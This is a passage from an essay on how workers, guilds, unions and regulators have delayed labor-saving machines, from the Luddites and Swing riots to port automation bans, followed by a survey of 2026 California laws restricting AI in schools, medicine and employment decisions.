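About two centuries later, the Luddites of Nottinghamshire broke knitting frames descended from Lee's. English judges had once protected established trades from competition, and the Stuart monarchs had blocked machines several times. But in 1769 Parliament made destroying machinery punishable by death, and the courts increasingly ruled in favor of employers. Workers who could no longer win in court turned to strikes and riots. Desmet and colleagues see the growing violence around 1800 as a sign that the guilds were losing power.

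The workers had good reason to object. Frey (2019) notes in *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt* that output per worker in Britain rose 46 percent between 1770 and 1840, while average real wages stagnated. The Luddites had no vote, so they petitioned Parliament and broke machines. During the risings of 1811 to 1816, the government sent 12,000 troops against them, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsular War in 1808. Frey, as quoted by Frey and Rahbari, concludes that the Luddites achieved nothing except to make the government send a larger army against them, which implies that they caused no delay.

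Troops were only part of the reason the movement ended. Desmet and colleagues cite evidence that mill workers turned against machines only after Britain cut off trade with France during the Napoleonic Wars, and that they stopped once trade resumed. Higher wages and cheaper food also helped calm them. In the West of England in 1795, a trade boom had similarly ended resistance to the scribbling machine, which prepared wool for spinning. Large employers could also protect their mills by hiring guards.

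### Machine-breaking in France

French workers seem to have had more success. Mokyr describes how the *compagnonnages*, powerful workers' organizations, used sabotage and arson for much of the 18th century to hold back the Hollander, a machine that turned rags into pulp for paper. The carpenters' guild also blocked the use of iron in construction for a long time. In 1789, as crowds in Paris stormed the Bastille, woolen workers in Saint-Sever destroyed all the machines in use there. That year, artisans in Saint-Étienne also wrecked the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, a manufacturer interested in mass-producing flatware.

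Frey's thesis doesn't explain this well, because the French Crown often wanted the machines. Mokyr writes that the Crown gave inventors pensions, privileges and monopolies to get around the guilds, which local authorities often supported. In the 1560s, Charles IX personally overruled the armorers of Paris after they stopped three coppersmiths from making an improved helmet, but a king couldn't intervene in every workshop. Napoleon's government later promoted new technology much more aggressively.

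Mokyr admits that it is hard to test how much more effective French resistance was than British, and the effects of the wool industry riots are unclear. The fate of some inventions is clearer. Armorers resisted Honoré Blanc's attempt to make muskets from interchangeable parts, a method that later became known as the American System. Fifty years after Blanc's attempt, Barthélemy Thimonnier's sewing machine also met resistance in France, and sewing machines went on to transform clothing manufacture in the United States.

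### The Swing riots

English farm laborers succeeded in resisting machines where the Luddites had failed, although the state punished them just as harshly. Before mechanization, they spent much of the winter beating grain from its husks with flails. This work, called threshing, could provide up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and it spread faster after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

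Riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread across 45 counties in the name of a fictional leader, Captain Swing. They involved more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium contributed to the riots, as did threshing machines. To isolate the effect of the machines, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared their locations with records of riots from 1830 to 1832 in 9,674 parishes. They located the machines by searching 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, either for farms that had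 a machine or from manufacturers listing their customers, and added machines mentioned in agricultural surveys.

Parishes with at least one recorded machine had a 26.1 percent chance of a riot, compared with 13.6 percent for parishes with none. After adjusting for factors such as population density, the share of people working in agriculture, and distance from the first riot, Caprettini and Voth found that each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots in a parish, more than the average parish's total of 0.31.

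This correlation doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots, because some other feature of a parish could have encouraged both. Farmers may also have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils. As the share of heavy clay soil in a parish rises from zero to 100 percent, the number of machines falls by half. If soil affected rioting only through the machines, then the difference in riots between parishes with heavy and light soil shows the machines' effect on rioting.

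That assumption can't be proved, but the evidence supports it. Heavy soil wasn't associated with poor relief, population density, the share of farm workers, the total share of land under cereals, or unrest before 1830.

By this method, each additional machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 more riots. That figure is too large to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so 6.4 riots for each would come to about 0.4 riots per parish, more than took place. Most machines are probably missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but one had been advertised in only 36 of them. If the records include about one machine in nine, each real machine caused closer to 0.7 riots. The evidence that machines caused unrest is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect.

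In the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where laborers could more easily find other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, where laborers had often kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these two results as suggestive because they couldn't use the soil method for them.

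*Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth 2017), an earlier version of the study, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in the areas with riots. The published version focuses on what caused the unrest and doesn't repeat that finding in its abstract or conclusions. Mokyr also holds that the riots slowed the spread of threshing machines, but he doesn't say for how long. The riots therefore probably delayed adoption, but the length of the delay is unclear. Some farmers may also have had other reasons to avoid saving labor. In 1852, the agricultural writer James Caird described an Oxfordshire farmer with so many workers to employ that he had them dig with spades instead of plowing.

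Mokyr contrasts the farm laborers with the handloom weavers, who rioted against the power loom in the 1820s but didn't slow its adoption. One plausible reason for the difference is that factories were easier to guard than barns and haystacks, which anyone could set on fire at night. Farmers also paid local taxes that supported the unemployed, so a farmer who replaced his workers with machines might still have to help feed them.

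### The Shanghai cotton mill

Frey's thesis fits a later case in China much better. In 1876, a company in Shanghai planned to make cotton cloth with English steam-powered machinery. According to a British consular report quoted by Desmet and colleagues, the cotton cloth guild resolved that nobody should be allowed to buy machine-made cloth. The company's Chinese backers withdrew, and local officials refused to support the plan because they feared riots.

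Desmet and colleagues don't say when a steam mill opened in the city, so we can't calculate the exact delay in this case. But Chinese craft guilds remained powerful until the early 20th century, and the last ones disappeared only after the Communist victory in 1949. The guilds also had other ways to stop a machine. One steam-powered cotton mill failed because growers refused to sell it cotton.

Trade eventually weakened the guilds, because a guild that could keep foreign machines out of its city found it much harder to keep out the goods made with them abroad. China had no railroad system in 1870 but had 13,441 kilometers of track by 1913, and the number of ports open to foreign trade rose from 5 to 92 by 1917.

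### Why some delays lasted

| Machine | Who objected | How | Did it hold? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gig mill, England | Cloth shearers | Law of 1551, lawsuits, strikes, violence | Partly | Over two centuries on paper; nearly 20 years in the West of England |
| Stocking frame, England | The queen, in legend | Refusal of a patent | There was no ban | Probably a few decades at most |
| Ribbon loom, Leiden | Guilds | Request for a city ban | No | None |
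| Ribbon loom, other cities | Guilds and city governments | City bans | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Textile machines, England, 1811–16 | Luddites | Machine-breaking | No | Little or none |
| Hollander, France | Paper workers | Sabotage and arson | For a time | Much of the 18th century |
| Threshing machine, England | Farm laborers | Riots and arson | Partly | Possibly decades in riot areas |
| Steam cotton mill, Shanghai | Cotton cloth guild | Boycott and threat of riots | Yes | Unknown |

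Guilds were strongest when they controlled the whole local market. Desmet and colleagues explain why with a model of two cities. If the cities don't trade, an industry that adopts a machine gains no new customers, so it can't earn enough extra profit to compensate the workers the machine displaces, and they block the machine. Once the cities trade, the industry can take customers from the other city, and resistance ends when the gains are large enough to compensate the displaced workers.

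Distances between cities are consistent with this. In 1400, sellers in an average English city had to reach 93 kilometers out to find as many customers elsewhere as they had at home. By 1800 the distance had fallen to 21 kilometers, while in China it was still 53 in 1893. English counties with more competition between cities also produced more patents. The model predicts that English guilds would stop resisting around 1822, which is roughly right, but it sets the cost of new machinery using a textile mill's profits from 1792 to 1812, so the prediction is not based purely on earlier data.

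The ruler's attitude had a less consistent effect. Officials in Shanghai helped the guild win by refusing to support the mill. But the French Crown often couldn't protect the inventors it favored, and when the British state crushed the Swing rioters, the threshing machines didn't come straight back. So although the government of industrial Britain stopped blocking machines, some of its people still blocked them.

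Resistance most often failed because a competitor could use the machine and sell to the same customers. Leiden's government worried about competition from Delft, and Wiltshire's shearers lost business to Gloucester. Competition seems to have done less to weaken the Swing riots, even though English farmers sold grain in a highly commercial market, because the riots reached 45 counties and many competing farmers faced the same threat.

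A profession that tries to keep AI out of its work today is more like the Wiltshire shearers, because its clients can get the same service elsewhere without leaving home. Firms in that profession may not support the effort for long, either. Mokyr finds that owners of old equipment rarely fought new machines because they could buy the new ones themselves, whereas workers couldn't replace their skills so easily.

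These cases mostly concern the use of machines and offer less evidence about their development. Mokyr argues that strong resistance also discourages invention. Caprettini and Voth reported that patenting slowed after the Swing riots, which fits that argument, but the slowdown was local, and inventors elsewhere could carry on.

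## How unions, professions and regulators delayed machines after 1900

After 1900, workers in industrial democracies could strike, sign binding contracts and vote for the people who wrote the rules. Some used these powers to keep machines out, while others accepted the machines and delayed only the job losses. American railroads, for instance, replaced steam locomotives with diesels in about two decades, but for much longer they kept paying men whose job had been to tend the boiler.

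### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

A machine can also spread slowly when nobody manages to block it. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a switch that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the US network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why this took so long at a company that had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and employed more operators than all other workers combined.

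The telephone operators had defenders. Newspapers reported the job losses at each changeover to dial, and Congress held hearings at which AT&T's executives faced the operators' union. But dial service grew from 32 percent of the network in 1930 to 60 percent in 1940.

Feigenbaum and Gross find that AT&T was slow to automate mainly because it had built its whole business around operators, who also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped confused callers. A dial system needed new handsets, directories and sometimes buildings. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T had to put letters beside the numbers on the dial. In a simple model of such a firm, automating one central task loses money if the machine fits badly with the rest of the business, even when it does that task more cheaply.

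The size of the market explains much of the remaining delay. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion connections. This made operators very costly in large cities, while they stayed affordable in small towns. Feigenbaum and Gross used more than 26,000 newspaper pages and AT&T's records to work out when each city switched. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least begun switching, compared with 7 percent of those outside the top 500.

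AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so the pace at which it automated might not be typical. But regulators let it raise prices to cover new equipment, which should have encouraged automation. State-owned telephone services were just as slow. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

Long lags are also normal for technology. Glenbrook's *Technology Adoption* summarizes a study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, which found that countries adopted them an average of 47 years after invention, with shorter lags for newer ones. The years since a machine's invention are therefore a poor measure of resistance compared with how far a place with resistance fell behind similar places without it.

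### Paying dockworkers to accept the container

Container shipping began in 1956 and threatened most of the work of loading ships by hand. According to Marc Levinson, a historian of the container, both American dockworkers' unions saw the danger. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, fought automation, while the ILWU, on the Pacific coast, decided to accept it in exchange for payment.

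FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* recounts that the ILWU's leader, Harry Bridges, and his colleagues had concluded that they could hold out against new methods for only so long. In October 1960 they signed the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*, which let employers change work methods, use labor-saving devices and stop hiring men they didn't need. In return, employers promised to pay $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already collected.

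The fund guaranteed a minimum income to workers who lost hours to mechanization, but not to those who lost hours in a recession. It covered only men who were already fully registered, which excluded casual workers and later recruits. The employers could cut their payments by up to $13,650 for each day of a forbidden strike.

The fund totaled $29 million. FoundSF estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, so employers paid roughly a seventh of their savings for the workers' consent, plus the wage and pension increases they granted. The workers were also lucky in their timing, as Journal of Commerce's *East is West, West is East* credits the Vietnam War and a boom in Asian imports with keeping them employed. In 1971 they struck for 134 days, partly over who would pack and unpack containers, but by then containers already dominated the industry.

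The International Longshoremen's Association's (ILA) resistance ended in payment too. Strikers closed ports from Maine to Texas to keep work gangs at 20 men when shipowners wanted 17, as Time's *Strike for a Scalp* reported. But in November 1960, arbitrators in New York ordered shipping lines to pay into a fund for each ton of container cargo packed by workers outside the union. The rate was 35 cents on ordinary ships and a dollar on ships fitted mainly for containers. The union added a dollar in 1971 and another in 1977, and later funds have brought the total to $5.60 a ton.

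The ILA also won a guaranteed annual income for displaced members. Levinson reports that in 2005 a tax on containers was still funding payments to New York dockworkers who had supposedly lost their jobs to the container. But the port of New York had moved rapidly to containers in the 1960s and 1970s, and neither union seems to have delayed the container by more than a few years.

### The contract that bans automated ports until 2030

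Dockworkers' unions have resisted the next generation of port machines more successfully on the Atlantic coast than on the Pacific. Pacific employers won the right to automate terminals in 2008, and Pacific Maritime Association (2019) describes two automated terminals that followed. The ILWU has since mostly failed to undo that concession. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, the ILA's contract for 2018 to 2024 already banned fully automated terminals, according to IHS Markit.

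The contract allowed partial automation. Rail-mounted cranes, which stack containers tightly in the yard and need a human for only part of the job, reached Virginia in 2007 and the port of New York and New Jersey in 2014. Cello Square's *ILA targets rail-mounted gantry cranes amid impasse in port labor talks* notes that the union failed to stop them under three successive contracts. The employers' group USMX, in *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), claims that one terminal nearly doubled its volume with these cranes and that hours worked rose equally. If so, growth protected those jobs, and jobs at a port with flat traffic might be less secure.

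In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association struck for three days at 36 ports. The strike ended when employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, and the two sides put off the question of automation until January. In December, President-elect Donald Trump came out against port automation. According to Husch Blackwell's *Strike Averted* (2025), the two sides reached a deal six days before a second strike was due.

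Until September 30, 2030, the USMX *Master Contract* signed in March 2025 bans terminals and cargo equipment that run without human interaction. It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. An employer that wants any other significant new technology must first negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to a joint committee for 30 days and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. An employer can expect an answer in about seven months, plus the time the hearings take.

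The contract allows new yard cranes, even remotely operated ones, but each needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. An employer that breaks the technology rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may stop work. The top basic wage rises from $39 to $63 an hour.

By 2030 the union will have kept full automation out for 12 years, but for partial automation it mostly has a right to bargain rather than a veto. The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* reports that the union's president, Harold Daggett, said the deal gave "full protections against automation". That overstates the union's gains, as does Leicht's account of the dispute as a simple defeat for automation.

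The ILA could do even this much because its contract covers every major port from Maine to Texas. A shipping line that leaves New York for Savannah finds the same union there, whereas Wiltshire's cloth shearers lost their trade to cheaper mills in Gloucester. Shipping lines also had to sign a "subscription agreement", which required a line that used ILA labor in one port to use it in all of them.

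### Firemen without fires and type that nobody printed

A steam locomotive needed a fireman to feed and watch its boiler. A diesel has no boiler fire, but in 1937 American railroads agreed to keep firemen on most of their diesel locomotives. Diesels were still rare, so the promise seemed likely to cost little. By 1960 diesels had replaced almost all the steam engines, and the railroads wanted to eliminate the firemen's jobs.

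A presidential commission sided with the railroads in 1962. The union threatened a national strike, and in August 1963 Congress imposed arbitration for the first time in peacetime. The arbitrators let railroads eliminate about 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Men with long service kept their positions, and some of the others received severance pay. The union fought on until 1972, when it agreed to let the remaining jobs disappear as their holders retired or were promoted. The firemen had held on for 27 years before the first large cuts and 35 before the final settlement, but their resistance did not keep any diesels out of service.

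Similarly, when an advertiser gave a New York newspaper a ready-made printing plate, union rules required the paper's printers to set the same advertisement again in type, which they then melted down. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that this "bogus" work was legal. A 114-day strike in 1962 and 1963 closed the city's main papers, and the printers kept tight limits on automatic typesetting while papers elsewhere began to use computers.

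In 1974, the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* won the right to automate in exchange for promising about 1,800 printers jobs for life. The *Times* printed its last edition from metal type in July 1978. New York's typesetters had held off automation for about 12 years longer than those at the first American papers to use computers, but several of the city's papers had gone out of business in the meantime. Strikes, television and the move to the suburbs all contributed to those closures.

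London's printers refused a similar bargain. *The Times* stopped publishing for nearly a year from December 1978 in a dispute over staffing and computer typesetting, and resumed without winning the right to have journalists enter their own text. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch, who had since bought the paper, moved his newspapers to a plant in Wapping that he had equipped in secret, staffed it with members of the electricians' union, and dismissed about 5,500 striking workers. New laws had restricted the picketing that might have stopped him. The strikers gave up after a year, and other London papers soon adopted the technology. London's printers had delayed it by roughly a decade compared with American papers, but they got much worse terms than New York's printers had.

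### Seventy years of full-service gasoline

The longest delay protected gas station owners at least as much as workers. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own gasoline in 1949, officially because of the risk of fire. Established stations had wanted the law because a self-service competitor was undercutting their prices. Oregon passed a similar ban in 1951.

Many other states also had fire rules that banned self-service gasoline, but most dropped them in the 1960s and 1970s as self-service proved safe. Oregon allowed it first in rural counties and then, in 2023, in the whole state, though stations in larger counties must still offer attendants. New Jersey's ban was still in force in 2025. The two states have delayed a very simple machine by about half a century compared with the rest of the country.

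New Jersey's ban on self-service gas costs drivers a little money but spares them from getting out in the cold to pump it. They have told pollsters for years that they like the ban. Attendants have no powerful union, and they haven't needed one, because the ban stays in force until a majority of legislators votes to repeal it.

### Was nuclear power stopped by politics?

Nuclear power, Leicht's other main comparison, is the most important case because opponents in several rich countries limited an entire technology that governments supported. Austrians voted in 1978, by one percentage point, never to open a reactor they had already built. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, which cost more than $5 billion, never entered commercial service because the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan.

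But few people opposed nuclear power to save their jobs. Its opponents feared accidents, radioactive waste and nuclear weapons, and construction unions generally wanted the plants. Nuclear power is therefore a better comparison for public fear of AI than for accountants defending their work.

The timing also weakens the claim that the accident at Three Mile Island stalled American nuclear power, because the industry was already in trouble when the accident happened in March 1979. Utilities had ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but orders collapsed soon afterward, and utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978. After the oil shock of 1973, growth in electricity demand fell by more than half, and high interest rates made slow projects ruinously expensive. Three Mile Island then made recovery much harder.

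Historians and engineers disagree about how much of the rising cost of nuclear plants was political. Regulators changed safety rules during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work, and lawsuits added years of interest payments. Arnulf Grubler (2010), in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up*, found that costs also rose in France, where centralized government gave opponents few ways to interfere. This suggests that the technology itself caused part of the increase.

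Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, found much milder cost increases in many countries than in the United States, and falling costs in South Korea. A country's institutions evidently made a large difference. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, attributed more than half of the cost increase in American projects from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labor. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. Politics probably turned a slump into a standstill of about 35 years, but economics also contributed throughout.

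The standstill also slowed the development of new civilian reactors. With no orders for reactors, American manufacturers had little reason to pay for new designs, and Congress stopped funding an advanced reactor at Clinch River in 1983. The US Navy, which had its own budget and didn't depend on customers, kept developing reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers.

### A test across 23 countries

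Individual cases can mislead because people remember the dramatic ones. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2005) studied the effect of lobbies using data on 20 technologies, from spinning machines to mobile phones, in 23 industrial countries over about two centuries. They couldn't observe lobbying directly, so they looked for the pattern it should leave in the data.

In their model, producers of an old technology can pay legislators to burden a new one with regulation. This is pointless if the new technology is so much better that customers would choose it anyway. Let *d* be the productivity of the new technology relative to the old, *a* the cost of supplying either one, *t* the extra cost that regulation adds to the new one, and α a measure of how strongly output responds to the amount used. The new technology wins despite regulation if

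*d* × (*a* / (*a* + *t*))^α ≥ 1.

If α is 0.5 and regulation doubles the cost, a new technology is still adopted if it is at least 1.41 times as productive as the old one. Below that level, the old producers can delay it if their profits are large enough to compensate legislators for the political risk. The model assumes they can't delay it forever, because the new technology keeps getting cheaper.

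Lobbies should therefore matter most where two things coincide: a new technology with a close competitor, such as trucks competing with trains, and a political system that is easy to lobby. Comin and Hobijn measured the second with four features: weak democracy, military rule, ineffective courts, and a legislature with a free hand to pass regulations. They then estimated

*y* = *D* + β₁*X* + β₂*R* + β₃(*I* × *R*) + error,

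where *y* is how far a technology has spread and *D* captures the normal pattern for that technology at that time. *X* stands for income, schooling and electricity production, *R* for the political features, and *I* is 1 if the technology has a close predecessor and 0 if not. The effect of lobbies shows up in β₃. A country that is simply badly run should be slow with every technology, so the comparison between the two groups of technologies removes much of that problem.

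All four features had the expected effect. Comin and Hobijn calculate that lobbying accounts for about half of the remaining variation in how far technologies with a close predecessor had spread. Their example is Japan, which had caught up with France in telephones per person by the early 1930s. A military government then protected domestic producers from foreign investment, and Japan fell behind again until 1960. The war must also explain some of that gap.

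Some of the results are fragile. The effect of courts disappears in several of the stricter tests. When Comin and Hobijn use only changes within countries over time, the effects of democracy and military rule shrink by about half and, in one of their two ways of sorting the technologies, are indistinguishable from chance. The effect of free-handed legislatures remains. The sorting also involves judgment. They treat industrial robots, which raised productivity up to fourfold, as far ahead of what came before, but count airplanes, which were four or five times as fast, as close to their predecessors. They checked that no single technology drives the results.

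For AI, the study's main limitation is that robots are the only labor-saving technology in its sample. It is good evidence that threatened producers can slow a competing product, but it offers little evidence about threatened workers. The United States would also score as hard to lobby because it is a democracy with working courts, and as easy to lobby because it has powerful legislatures.

### What long delays had in common

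The table measures delay against similar places or employers where possible.

| Case | Lever | Years of delay | What ended it | Were workers paid to accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators, US (control) | Protest, hearings | Little or none from resistance; 59 from first to last AT&T conversion | Better technology, larger markets | Not through a general bargain |
| Containers, Pacific coast | Work rules | About 4 at most | Agreement of 1960 | Yes, $29 million |
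| Containers, Atlantic and Gulf coasts | Strikes, gang sizes | A few at most | Arbitration and later contracts | Yes, levies and guaranteed income |
| Fully automated ports, Atlantic and Gulf coasts | Union contract | 12 by 2030 | Still in force | Large raises, but no consent to full automation |
| Firemen on diesels, US | Contract, strike threats | None for the diesel; 27 to 35 for the job cuts | Congress, then a settlement | Partly |
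| Typesetters, New York | Strikes, work rules | About 12 | Agreement of 1974 | Yes, jobs for life |
| Typesetters, London | Strikes, control of staffing | About 10 | Mass dismissal in 1986 | No, defeated first |
| Self-service gasoline, New Jersey and Oregon | State law | About 50 | Oregon's repeal in 2023; New Jersey's ban outlasted it | No |
| Nuclear power, US | Licensing, lawsuits, local refusal | About 35 without a lasting order; politics' share disputed | New orders from 2008 | Not a dispute over jobs |

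The long delays mostly involved work tied to a place. Nobody can unload a ship in New York from another country, and few New Jersey drivers cross a state line to pump their own gasoline. Most of the office work that AI threatens isn't tied to a place, so AI is harder to keep out of that work than out of treating hospital patients or driving taxis.

Enforcement was also easy. A union official could see whether a locomotive had a fireman or a crane had an operator. Nuclear plants were even easier to police, because a utility needed a license before it could operate one. Few uses of AI are as visible as these, since a contract drafted by AI, for example, looks much like any other.

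Delay lasted longest where it cost each customer little. Drivers barely notice the price of an attendant, but the railroads paid the wages of tens of thousands of firemen and kept pressing until Congress acted. Delaying AI might also cost each customer little at first, when AI saves a client only a few hours of a lawyer's time. As the models improve, keeping them out becomes more expensive, and in Comin and Hobijn's terms *d* rises until regulation can no longer block them.

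Union contracts expire, so a union must win its restrictions again every few years, whereas New Jersey's station owners had to win their law only once. Professions that get AI restrictions written into law could therefore keep them for a long time, at least on paper, but they may need to act quickly. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that a new industry gains political power as its money, jobs and organization grow, until lawmakers can no longer restrain it. This is a theory, not a historical finding, but it fits the order of events in New Jersey, where the law passed before self-service had many owners or customers to defend it.

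Employers adopting AI also have no obvious way to buy workers' consent. On the Pacific docks and at New York's newspapers, a few employers stood to gain most of the savings, and they could pay one union that represented nearly all the affected workers. Most office workers have no union that could sign such a deal, which makes them easier to replace one at a time but also gives them more reason to demand legal protection.

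A law of that kind might not cost AI developers much. The firemen's long resistance cost the builders of diesel locomotives nothing, because railroads bought the locomotives anyway. If a state requires a human accountant to sign every tax return an AI prepares, the client pays for the accountant and the AI company still gets paid.

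## Limits on AI at work so far

California's unions have won more written limits on AI at work than unions in any other American state. In 2026, labor leaders gave Governor Gavin Newsom nine AI bills and told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). He ended up giving them most of what they wanted, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026).

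How much such laws slow AI depends on the kind of limit they set. A law can ban employers from replacing a person with AI, or it can let AI do the work but require a human to make the decision. It can also make employers notify workers about AI or bargain with them over it. Workers can also accept AI on the condition that employers get their consent and pay them, as Hollywood's actors have done. A ban can keep a machine out completely, as the dockworkers' contract does with fully automated terminals until 2030, while the other limits mostly make AI more expensive to use.

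### Jobs that only people may hold

California's plainest ban covers public schools. GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026) gives the text of the law, which defines every public school employee and every contractor who performs services in a public school as a "natural person". A district therefore can't appoint an AI system as a teacher, nurse or counselor. Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026) reports that the original bill was much broader. It would have stopped schools and colleges from requiring staff to use education technology and from relying on AI-generated information in employment decisions. Legislators cut those parts because they worried about how schools would carry them out.

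AB 2148 doesn't set a minimum number of teachers for a school. It doesn't stop a district from buying tutoring software, giving each teacher more students, and leaving posts empty when teachers retire.

A similar law protects the faculty of California State University, the largest public four-year university in the country. *SB 928* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the instructor of record for every course to be a person, along with every librarian, counselor and coach. It explicitly lets employees use AI tools in their work. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0.

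Cal State had little reason to fight SB 928. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026) found few examples of the university trying to replace faculty with AI. The university signed a $17 million contract for ChatGPT in 2025 and has since renewed it for three years at $13 million a year. Some faculty are also keen to use AI. When an administrator at the Sacramento campus offered to build tutoring bots from professors' course materials, 18 professors sent theirs in on the first day. Patrick Oberle, a geography professor there, fears that a campus could push professors to let AI do more of their grading and then enlarge their classes, which SB 928 wouldn't prevent.

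Customer service workers got some protection from California's *AB 1609* (GovBuddy, 2026), which applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When a customer asks for a human, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect one within 15 minutes or to arrange an appointment within one business day. Fines run up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The CWA, which represents communications workers, expects the law to help protect its members' jobs. But a chatbot may still answer first and handle everyone who doesn't ask for a person. The human agent can also be a contractor or work outside California.

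### Decisions that only people may make

SB 947 is the best known of the 2026 laws. It governs the use of automated systems to discipline or fire workers, and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) gives the details:

- An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision.
- An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a human corroborate the result, and must drop the result if the human can't.
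- The worker then gets a written notice with a human contact, and can ask for a description of the data that the system used.

Suppose software ranks 200 call-center workers and recommends firing the bottom ten. The company breaks the law if it fires them automatically. It complies if a manager checks each worker's record, agrees with the software and sends the notices. The manager may use the same data as the software. If the ranking is only one of several factors and the company doesn't primarily rely on it, none of these duties apply.

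The penalty is $500 per violation, about 30 hours' pay at California's 2026 minimum wage. State officials and public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. Once an official shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules, which helps workers considerably.

The National Law Review reports that Newsom vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in 2025 because he considered its restrictions too broad and its notice requirements "unfocused". SB 7 would have required notices to job applicants as well as employees. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the 2026 version also dropped an appeals process, workers' right to sue and coverage of contractors. Drivers for companies such as Lyft, which opposed the bill, are mostly contractors in California, so the law doesn't protect them when an app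 cuts them off.

SB 947 also does not cover the decision that many workers fear most. If a human manager closes a department because AI can do its work, no automated system has made the decision.

Medicine has a firmer rule because it already reserves many tasks for licensed professionals. Under GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a hospital, clinic or doctor's office may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a license, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. It must also take reasonable steps to let professionals use their own judgment when AI advises them. Routine documentation, reminders and patient messages are exempt. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) lists the association as neutral on the amended bill.

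AB 1979 covers institutions that treat patients. Its ban on independent clinical work by AI doesn't apply to a health chatbot that patients use at home, though California's medical privacy law does. Inside hospitals, an older rule probably protects more jobs. Since 2004 the state has set minimum numbers of nurses per patient, including one nurse for every two patients in intensive care, and hospitals can't go below these minimums however much work AI saves.

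Newsom vetoed a bill to protect nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI, as Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*. A nurse may therefore have the right to use her own judgment but less protection when she uses it to challenge the hospital's software.

Lawyers face a similar requirement. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a new law that stops them from "fully handing over" core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. A lawyer who reviews an AI draft still complies. Licensing is a much bigger obstacle for companies that want to replace the lawyer. In January 2023, DoNotPay planned to have its AI give arguments to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. It dropped the plan after state bar officials warned its founder that he could be prosecuted. But licensing rules can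 also change to allow AI. In 2025, the regulator of English solicitors authorized Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts.

Therapists have won some of the strictest professional limits on AI. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000, though therapists may use it for administrative work. California's SB 903 would bar psychotherapists from offering therapy through chatbots. The legislature sent it to Governor Newsom in 2026, but he left it out of the labor package he announced on September 30.

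SB 903 divided the health professions, and the California Medical Association opposed it. One likely reason is that the bill would also limit software that transcribes sessions, and many clinicians would like to stop typing notes. Because professionals use AI as well as compete with it, they are less reliable opponents than dockworkers.

Patients can get around a ban on AI therapy by asking a general-purpose chatbot for advice. In early 2025, before Illinois passed its ban, a national survey by RAND researchers found that about one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice. A licensing law is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't advertise therapy.

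### Notice of AI layoffs

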